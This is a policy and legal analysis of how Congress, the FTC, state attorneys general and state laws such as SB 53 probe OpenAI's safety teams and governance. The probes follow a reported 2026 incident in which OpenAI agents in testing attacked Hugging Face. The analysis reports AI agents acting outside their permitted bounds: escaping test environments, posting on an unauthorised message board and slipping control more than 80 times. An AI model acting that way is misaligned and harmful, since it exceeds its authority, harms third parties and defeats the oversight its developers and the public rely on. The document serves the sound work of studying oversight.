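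He requested internal policies, training materials, source code, communications, incident records and the agreements with the outside auditors. The summary doesn't mention any questions about the size of the safety teams or their place in the company. Even so, an investigator would learn more about the real chain of command from the internal messages than from an organisation chart, because the messages would show who had to ask whose permission.

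OpenAI first responded through the press, where a spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley had already complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from that report. If the company later sent him answers to the 16 questions, neither side seems to have made them public.

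He held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his own deadline. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that Chris Painter, president of METR, warned the senators that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to monitor them. Painter urged companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well the safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators supported him. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

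Hawley was more interested in liability. He proposed a law that would make companies liable for the actions of agents they designed recklessly, and let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* noted that it was unclear when he would introduce the bill. Such a law could make the work of safety teams important evidence in court, even though it would not mention them. A plaintiff trying to prove recklessness would want to know what the safety staff had warned of, who received the warning and what that person did about it.

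### The dismissed researchers and the whistleblower bill

The October dismissals finally led legislators to write about a personnel change. On 29 October Casar and other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the three researchers and further security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reported that the House members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

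The letter also contained a possible answer to question 6 from August, which Altman had not answered. Citing the New York Times, the legislators wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The legislators pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings.

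If the newspaper's account is right, it is stronger evidence about OpenAI's governance than any of the reorganisations. It describes staff who saw a specific weakness, told the people who could fix it, and were overruled to keep to a release schedule. It also shows the limits of a letter, because Casar had asked the right question but got the answer from journalists. He hadn't put the warnings on his September list of open matters, perhaps because he had no reason yet to suspect that there had been any.

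The legislators asked for a reply by 13 November, and none seems to have become public.

In May 2025, Grassley and co-sponsors from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would forbid companies to retaliate against workers who report a security flaw in an AI system, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to the public. Workers who lost their jobs over such a report could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided the case within 180 days, go to court. Companies could not use employment contracts to make staff sign these rights away. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it does not appear to have become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

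The bill might not have helped the three researchers much. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company with the authority to act on them. It would probably not cover conversations with a researcher at an outside nonprofit, which are part of the dispute at OpenAI.

### The questions sorted by kind of evidence

The table sorts the requests that come closest to OpenAI's internal organisation by the five kinds of evidence an authority can look for.

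| Kind of evidence | What legislators requested | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Rules against retaliation, and channels for whistleblowers | Schatz and colleagues, 2024 |
| Written policies | Rules for escalating an incident to the leadership | Casar and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Named responsibilities | Who classified the models, and when | Casar and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Named responsibilities | The board committee's role in the investigation | Blumenthal, September 2026 |
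| Resources | Share of computing power given to safety research | Schatz and colleagues, 2024 |
| Reporting lines and the power to stop a launch | To whom the whistleblower channels report | Schatz and colleagues, 2024 |
| Records of decisions and changes | Committee recommendations that the company rejected | Blumenthal, September 2026 |
| Records of decisions and changes | Why testing continued after the early signs | Hawley, September 2026 |
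| Records of decisions and changes | Why OpenAI fired three researchers | Casar and colleagues, October 2026 |

The requests about resources and reporting lines both date from 2024, and neither concerns the number or position of safety staff. By 2026 the legislators were mostly asking for records. That makes sense, because an attack leaves logs, messages and dates, which a legislator can request without any theory of how a company should be organised. To ask about reporting lines, a legislator must already believe it matters whether a safety team answers to the head of research.

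Some legislators may also have thought a headcount too easy to manipulate, since OpenAI could report a larger safety team by relabelling engineers. But the same objection applies to the 20% of computing power, and the senators still asked about that.

Legislators have also been willing to ask companies for personnel figures. In April 2026, senators wrote to nine companies asking how many Chinese nationals had access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The senators were treating staff as a possible source of leaks. A similar letter could ask how many employees test models for dangerous abilities and how that number has changed since the previous year. Companies could presumably provide those figures if they can count the people with access to their weights.

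### Why a company can ignore a letter

Casar could not compel an answer. A subpoena has to come from a committee acting under its own rules. House committee chairs can often issue one alone, while Senate chairs usually need a vote or the agreement of the committee's senior minority member. Casar sits on the House's oversight committee, but his party was in the minority throughout 2026. On the day he wrote to OpenAI, he and other Democrats also sent House Speaker Mike Johnson a letter, released by Casar's office, asking for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that only Johnson could make those hearings happen.

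Hawley is better placed because he chairs a subcommittee and belongs to the majority, so he could seek a subpoena if OpenAI ignored him or sent him links to its blog. He does not appear to have done so. The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee also had the power to compel documents when it wrote to Altman in May 2026. It requested OpenAI's policies for identifying and preventing conflicts of interest, to find out whether executives or directors could use charitable money to raise the value of companies in which they held shares (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The committee was examining how OpenAI is governed, but it was concerned with financial conflicts rather than safety.

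A company's lawyers may have another reason to prefer silence or published documents to new statements. Federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a congressional committee during an investigation, even in a voluntary answer. An executive who tells Hawley who approved a test, and gets it wrong, has created a new problem. OpenAI's reply to Casar mostly cited material that was already public, which a cautious lawyer would probably recommend whether or not the company had anything to hide.

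California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, which said it looked forward to providing him with information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 and will control both chambers of Congress, and with them the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027. The Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in 2026 will then be in the majority, and a committee chair who shares their concerns could subpoena the company for answers to the same questions. Whether that happens will depend on the committee's other priorities. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what legislators have said they plan to investigate, and most of its entries for late November concern Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the export of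 his company's chips to China.

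## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation and the White House accord

Unlike Casar, the FTC can compel OpenAI to answer its questions. It began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 and sent long demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The text of those demands does not appear to be public, so it is unknown whether they cover safety staff. Consumer protection law would allow questions about safety staff, but only to help prove something else, such as a false claim or an injury. Two weeks before the demands, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It deals more directly with how they organise themselves, but no court can enforce it.

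### When staffing becomes a legal question

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It does not require a company to have a safety team, so a developer can close one without breaking the law. The closure matters legally if the company's public claims depended on the team, or if losing the team weakened a safeguard so much that people were likely to be harmed.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

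Suppose a developer says on its product page that a dedicated safety team reviews every release. In March it dissolves the team and moves the members into product groups, but it leaves the claim on the page and releases a new model in May.

The FTC would have to show that the company was still making the claim to the public in May, which a saved copy of the page would prove. It would also have to show that the claim was misleading, which would require evidence about staffing. The company might answer that the same people reviewed the May model in their new roles. The claim may still have been true in substance if they reviewed it together and could still object to the release, but it was probably false if each of them looked at one part when a product manager asked. The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team depends on a similar distinction, and an investigator would need the same records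 to settle it, along with the sign-off for the release.

The remaining issue is materiality. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to customers, so the company would have to argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of who reviewed it. That argument is more convincing about someone who wants a recipe than about a parent or a hospital.

The company could have avoided the problem by deleting the sentence in March. A developer can break deception law by making a false claim about a safety team, but not merely by lacking one. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep public statements about staff vague, since a claim like "We take safety seriously" is nearly impossible to disprove.

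The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company broke no promise. Under a definition that Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and it outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data. A developer that ran dangerous tests with nobody assigned to read the security alerts might face a similar case. But the FTC would have to connect the lack of staff to an injury to consumers, and the direct victim of the July attack was a company, Hugging Face.

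The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and normally seeks an order governing its future conduct instead. In data security cases, these orders commonly require the company to name an employee to run its security programme. A settlement over AI safety could similarly require a company to name an employee to oversee testing.

### The chatbot orders of September 2025

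In September 2025 the FTC used its section 6(b) power to study the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, the agency wanted to know what the companies had done to make chatbots safe for young users, how they made money from users' attention, and how they disclosed their data collection.

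Axios's list of subjects does not include who did the safety work or whom they reported to. A company could describe its age checks and parental controls in full without naming anyone. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the study, which is not unusual. For an earlier study, it ordered social media companies to provide information in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

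An order of this kind can still require a company to produce its employees' informal messages. In October 2026 the FTC sent nine companies orders about how they use personal data to set prices and pay, and gave them 45 days to answer. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reported that the agency defined "document" to include chats, texts, direct messages and material on employees' own devices. With the same definition, an order to an AI developer could cover a tester's messages objecting to a launch and a manager's replies. It could not recover messages that had already disappeared, like those some of the dismissed OpenAI researchers exchanged on Signal.

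### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed its newer investigation on 30 September 2026. It concerned the risks to consumers from products made by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reported that a senior official had told Reuters the investigation also included METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face attack. METR presumably has correspondence with OpenAI's safety staff about what they would let METR see, so the FTC might learn something about the staff's authority without asking OpenAI.

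On 14 October the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each ran to more than 50 pages. An unnamed person told Curi that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that it planned to make top executives testify about their products. This summary doesn't mention staffing, but it is too brief to show that the demands leave it out.

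The list would suit a deception case because the FTC could compare what a company promised in its marketing materials with what its safeguard records show it did. Sometimes the FTC could make that comparison only by asking about staff or budgets. After the attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" so that it could intervene faster when its models misbehaved, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An investigator would need figures from before and after to check that statement.

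In its demands, the FTC probably asks who is responsible for particular safeguards, since investigators need names to decide whom to question. It is harder to guess whether it also asks how large the safety teams are or where they fit in the company's structure. The FTC asked Twitter about its layoffs, but Twitter was already under a consent order, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to be under one.

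Testimony could fill the gap, because a lawyer questioning an executive under oath can ask who approved a test and whether anyone objected, and can follow up when the answer is vague. Casar could not do this when OpenAI answered him with a list of links. On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency did not name the executives or the other companies.

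The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae. OpenAI has blamed agents that took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The FTC's investigators need to find out who wrote and approved the instructions if Ferguson is right, or who was supposed to be monitoring the agents if OpenAI is right.

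OpenAI said it would work constructively with the FTC. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change the design of its models. As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or dates for the testimony, and it does not appear to have done so since.

### What the states allege about safety staff

State attorneys general can sue under their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5. In August 2026 a coalition of them demanded more openness from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By mid-November at least eleven states had sued the company.

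On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight of the states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each filed a separate suit in its own state court. They allege that ChatGPT has hurt young users and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. OpenAI responded that the chatbot has protections for different ages that many other AI products lack.

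The claims that reporters have described concern the product more than the staff responsible for its safety. The claim that comes closest to concerning those staff is Arkansas's allegation that OpenAI told users ChatGPT was safe while knowing of serious risks, reported in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). To prove this, the state would have to show who knew, and safety staff's test results and warnings would be an obvious place to look. Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. Such an order would add an outside check without changing the company's internal reporting lines.

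Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whose state had sued in June, alleges much more directly that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Uthmeier also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If he proves the claim about Altman, it would show who made the final decision on that launch, which an organisation chart might not.

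So far this is only an allegation. The Florida Attorney General's complaint is based on personal knowledge of what the defendants said in public, and on "information and belief" for everything else, which means the plaintiff believes it but does not know it at first hand. If the case goes forward, Florida can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It could then question the people Altman allegedly overruled.

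California sued on 16 November, and one of its claims resembles the example of the dissolved team. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. Constant oversight requires staff, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday and lasted about two and a half days, so the state could ask who was on duty that weekend. If nobody was, the assurance was false. If staff were watching but missed the attack, the assurance may have been literally true and the oversight poor, which would weaken the deception case and perhaps strengthen an unfairness case.

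Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

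### The accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

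These measures concern how a company checks itself, which neither the FTC Act nor the state consumer laws address directly. Their effect depends on whether the auditor and the safety staff can reach the board committee directly or must go through the executives.

Well before the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI already had one of the three, a board Safety and Security Committee that could delay releases. The attack is weak evidence against such committees, because it came during internal testing, which a power over releases might not have covered. But it suggests that an accord would need to state what the committee oversees and when staff must report problems to it.

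A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer that never appointed an auditor would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, which could matter if it sells to the government.

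The FTC could enforce parts of the accord indirectly through Section 5. It has often accused companies of deception for falsely claiming to follow voluntary privacy programmes, and it could make the same argument against a developer that advertised that it followed the accord but had no board committee. Signing the accord might not be enough on its own, because a promise to the president is not obviously a claim aimed at customers. Ferguson would also have to want to bring the case. He co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* described as more interested in American leadership of the industry than in regulating it. That role has not kept him from investigating signatories, two of which he subpoenaed within about two weeks.

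### Whom the government's own testers answer to

The US government has its own small safety team, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This division of the Commerce Department assesses the safety of new AI systems. In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

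Critics of the arrangement worry that political staff could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Its defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more than the $10 million a year it now receives, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Companies face the same choice when they decide where to put a safety team, since a team close to the top is more likely to be heard but may find it harder to deliver bad news.

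The two former officials described an informal arrangement, so the centre's place on the Commerce Department's organisation chart may not have changed. An investigator who asked only for the chart could miss the White House's role. The same could happen at a developer whose head of safety formally reports to one executive but takes instructions from another.

The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

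## California and Delaware's conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and a charity controls OpenAI, so they have a power over the company that the FTC lacks. In October 2025 they used that power to set written terms for part of OpenAI's chain of command, in return for letting the company restructure. The terms cover the directors who oversee safety but not the staff who do the safety work.

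### The charity behind the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so the law leaves much of the enforcement to the state. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

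In May 2025, responding to a charity-law petition to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it was meeting its legal obligations but did not take up the arguments about the scope of his office's powers. By October, it had signed an agreement with him that described those powers as covering out-of-state nonprofits "such as" OpenAI.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After she and Bonta objected, OpenAI proposed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

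On 5 September 2025, the two officials wrote to OpenAI about their "serious concerns" over ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. They had met the company's lawyers in Wilmington earlier that week, according to the Associated Press's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). The letter was about a product, but OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously because both officials could still oppose the restructuring. They agreed not to in late October, when Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had reported that Delaware focused on putting safety ahead of financial interests.

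### The terms on safety

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company's value. It controls the company through a special class of shares, which gives the foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

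Most of the other safety terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors that can delay a release. The memorandum, published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), sets these rules:

- The committee oversees and reviews OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models.
- It can require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
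- Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of the company. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, kept the post.
- The chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security.
- The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

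The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights attached to its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

Delaware's published summary matches California's terms on the committee's powers and its chair. It describes the duty to notify more broadly, as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", and does not define "significant".

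The committee already had most of these powers. Its authority came from a board resolution of September 2024, and the memorandum describes the committee's right to approve the company's actions on safety as existing practice. California required the Foundation and the company to write that right into a contract and send Bonta a copy. The states' conditions therefore mainly made it harder for OpenAI to remove the committee's authority quietly.

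### From the committee to the company

Formally, the Foundation's board has the most authority. It chooses the company's directors, who oversee the executives, who manage the safety teams. The committee consists of Foundation directors, so it is outside the company's management, but it can review the company's work and stop a release without the chief executive's agreement.

The agreement gives staff, including the safety teams, no right to take a warning to the committee, and the chair's right to information depends on what the company's directors receive. If the internal team that saw an OpenAI agent on an unauthorised message board in May 2026 had told only its own manager, nobody would have had to tell Kolter unless someone passed the warning up to the company's board. The committee could have asked, because it can review how OpenAI develops models, but it would have needed a reason to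 ask about message boards.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a test, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The memorandum lets the committee require "mitigation measures", and the strongest example given is halting a release. The committee could argue that suspending a dangerous test is a milder measure and therefore permitted, but OpenAI could reply that a test is not a release. The contract on the committee's approval right may settle the point, but OpenAI has not published it.

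### A new chair and a moved safety team

California's memorandum would not require OpenAI to give notice if Kolter resigned and the Foundation appointed another of its directors to chair the committee. The new chair would have the same authority, and a change of chair is not among the events that require 21 days' notice. The memorandum names Kolter only as chair at the time of the restructuring. If his successor also sat on the company's board, OpenAI would be breaking the agreement, but it would still have no specific duty to tell Bonta in advance.

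Delaware's requirement is harder to judge. A lawyer could argue that replacing the chair of such an important committee is a significant change in governance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reads the requirement more narrowly. Its paragraph-by-paragraph check of both agreements says the 21-day notice covers a change of control, a change of mission and a cut in the rights of the special shares. On that reading, OpenAI would not have to tell Delaware about a new chair either.

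In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who also ran research. California's text did not require notice of this change, because it mentions no team below board level and the move left the committee's formal authority intact. Delaware's broader phrase, "corporate governance", could in theory cover the change, but it usually refers to boards, shareholders and their powers, not to a manager's reporting line.

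OpenAI may still have needed the committee's approval to move its safety teams under research. The contract gives the committee a say over company actions "relating to safety and security", which seems to cover the move, but the company could call it an ordinary staffing decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording because the company has never explained how it interprets "safety and security".

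Bonta could also simply ask OpenAI about the move. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations for these meetings. His staff could use them to ask why safety now reports to research, who approved the change and whether anyone objected. Neither side has published what they discuss, so he may have asked already.

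### Overlapping boards, missing staff and enforcement

Critics mainly object that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, were also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. In 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

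The two states partly addressed this by requiring the company's directors to put the mission first on safety. Someone who sits on both boards therefore has the same legal duty in each when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treated this as the most important concession and called the final deal a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. But outsiders can hardly check a director's motives, and a director who wants to release a model for commercial reasons can always argue that doing so serves humanity.

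Kolter gave the best evidence against Weissman's view in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. The committee has evidently used its power, but the public does not know when or why, or how long the delays lasted. Holding up a major launch against the executives' wishes would mean more than asking for another week of tests that everyone thought sensible.

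OpenAI also met the states' deadline for adding a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his statement on joining, Christiano said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published that October, accepted that his appointment met the requirement but called it the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards.

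Adding one expert does not solve the committee's lack of time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. *OpenAI Report Card* wrongly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation, free of charge, the employees and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The committee could presumably borrow company staff under this term, but they would then be checking their own employer's work. Independent staff would suit the committee better, but the states did not ask for any.

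Enforcement is also weak. California's memorandum sets no fines and appoints no outside monitor. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that need 21 days' notice, so he would have to pay for an expert to review a reorganisation of the safety team. When the deal was new, OpenAI did not answer a reporter's request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

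The agreement is still much stronger than a voluntary pledge. OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes, and it cannot end the agreement without Bonta's consent. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep the committee's chair off the company's board. The duty to put the mission first would be far harder to enforce, because the state would have to prove why the directors made a decision.

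### What happened in 2026

In May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He does not appear to have reopened it.

After the attack, OpenAI said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. The company has not disclosed whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments. Senator Blumenthal asked a similar question in September. As of that month, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still dated from before the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The company was due to publish its first annual report on its mission around the end of October, and critics had asked it to explain in the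 report how the committee had used its authority.

An investigation that Bonta opened in September led him to sue OpenAI in November for unfair competition and public nuisance, not to enforce the memorandum. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that no court had yet ruled on either claim. It is unclear whether Delaware has used its own conditions.

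He had practical reasons to choose those claims. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while the memorandum carries no penalties. He can also rely on what OpenAI did and told the public, without having to prove what its directors were thinking. The Foundation is a defendant, so if he wins, some of the penalties could come out of the charitable assets he is responsible for protecting.

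The suit also raises doubts about how much Bonta's office learned from its quarterly meetings with OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd losses of control it admitted to his office. If Bonta's staff asked about such incidents at a meeting and got no proper answer, they may also have a claim under the memorandum. If they never asked, they did not use a means of questioning OpenAI that Casar lacked.

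## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Bonta's memorandum binds only OpenAI. But since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has applied to every large frontier developer, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. All three require a developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company governs its safety work. None requires it to disclose how many people do that work or who they report to. Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 an independent auditor must assess how much authority a company gives the senior staff who carry out its framework.

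### What the laws share

In each state, a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first passed a rather different law and then amended it to follow California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The main differences that remain are these:

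| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Special protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

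California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, such as how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and how it protects its model weights. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The developer has to describe how it "approaches" this, so it could publish anything from a full organisation chart with names to a paragraph about a committee. The fourth subject is how the developer reviews test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. That is hard to describe without indicating who decides, though "senior leadership" might be enough.

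A company must then follow the framework it wrote. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, stresses that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. A complaint like Casar's, that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its framework prescribed, could now lead to a fine in California, whereas before 2026 it would have concerned only a broken promise.

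As a side effect, the rule gives developers a reason to avoid specific promises about staffing. A developer that promises a testing team of forty people can be fined for having twenty, but probably couldn't be fined if it had promised only "appropriate resources".

Large developers must review the framework every year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. Every three months or so, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. After a critical incident, they report the date, a short description and the reason it qualifies. Developers don't have to name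 a responsible person or give the size of a team in any of these documents.

### False statements and fines

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

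This ban may be easier than consumer protection law to use against a company's claim about its safety staff, because it does not depend on customers' choices. Bonta would have to show that the claim materially misrepresented how the company manages catastrophic risk, and a claim about a team that no longer exists could do that.

SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The law does not define how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a company that misses the same test on five models has broken its framework once or five times. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about its safety work breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

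### Protection for the people who do the work

The part of SB 53 most directly about safety teams is in California's Labor Code. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports, which was the senators' worry about OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

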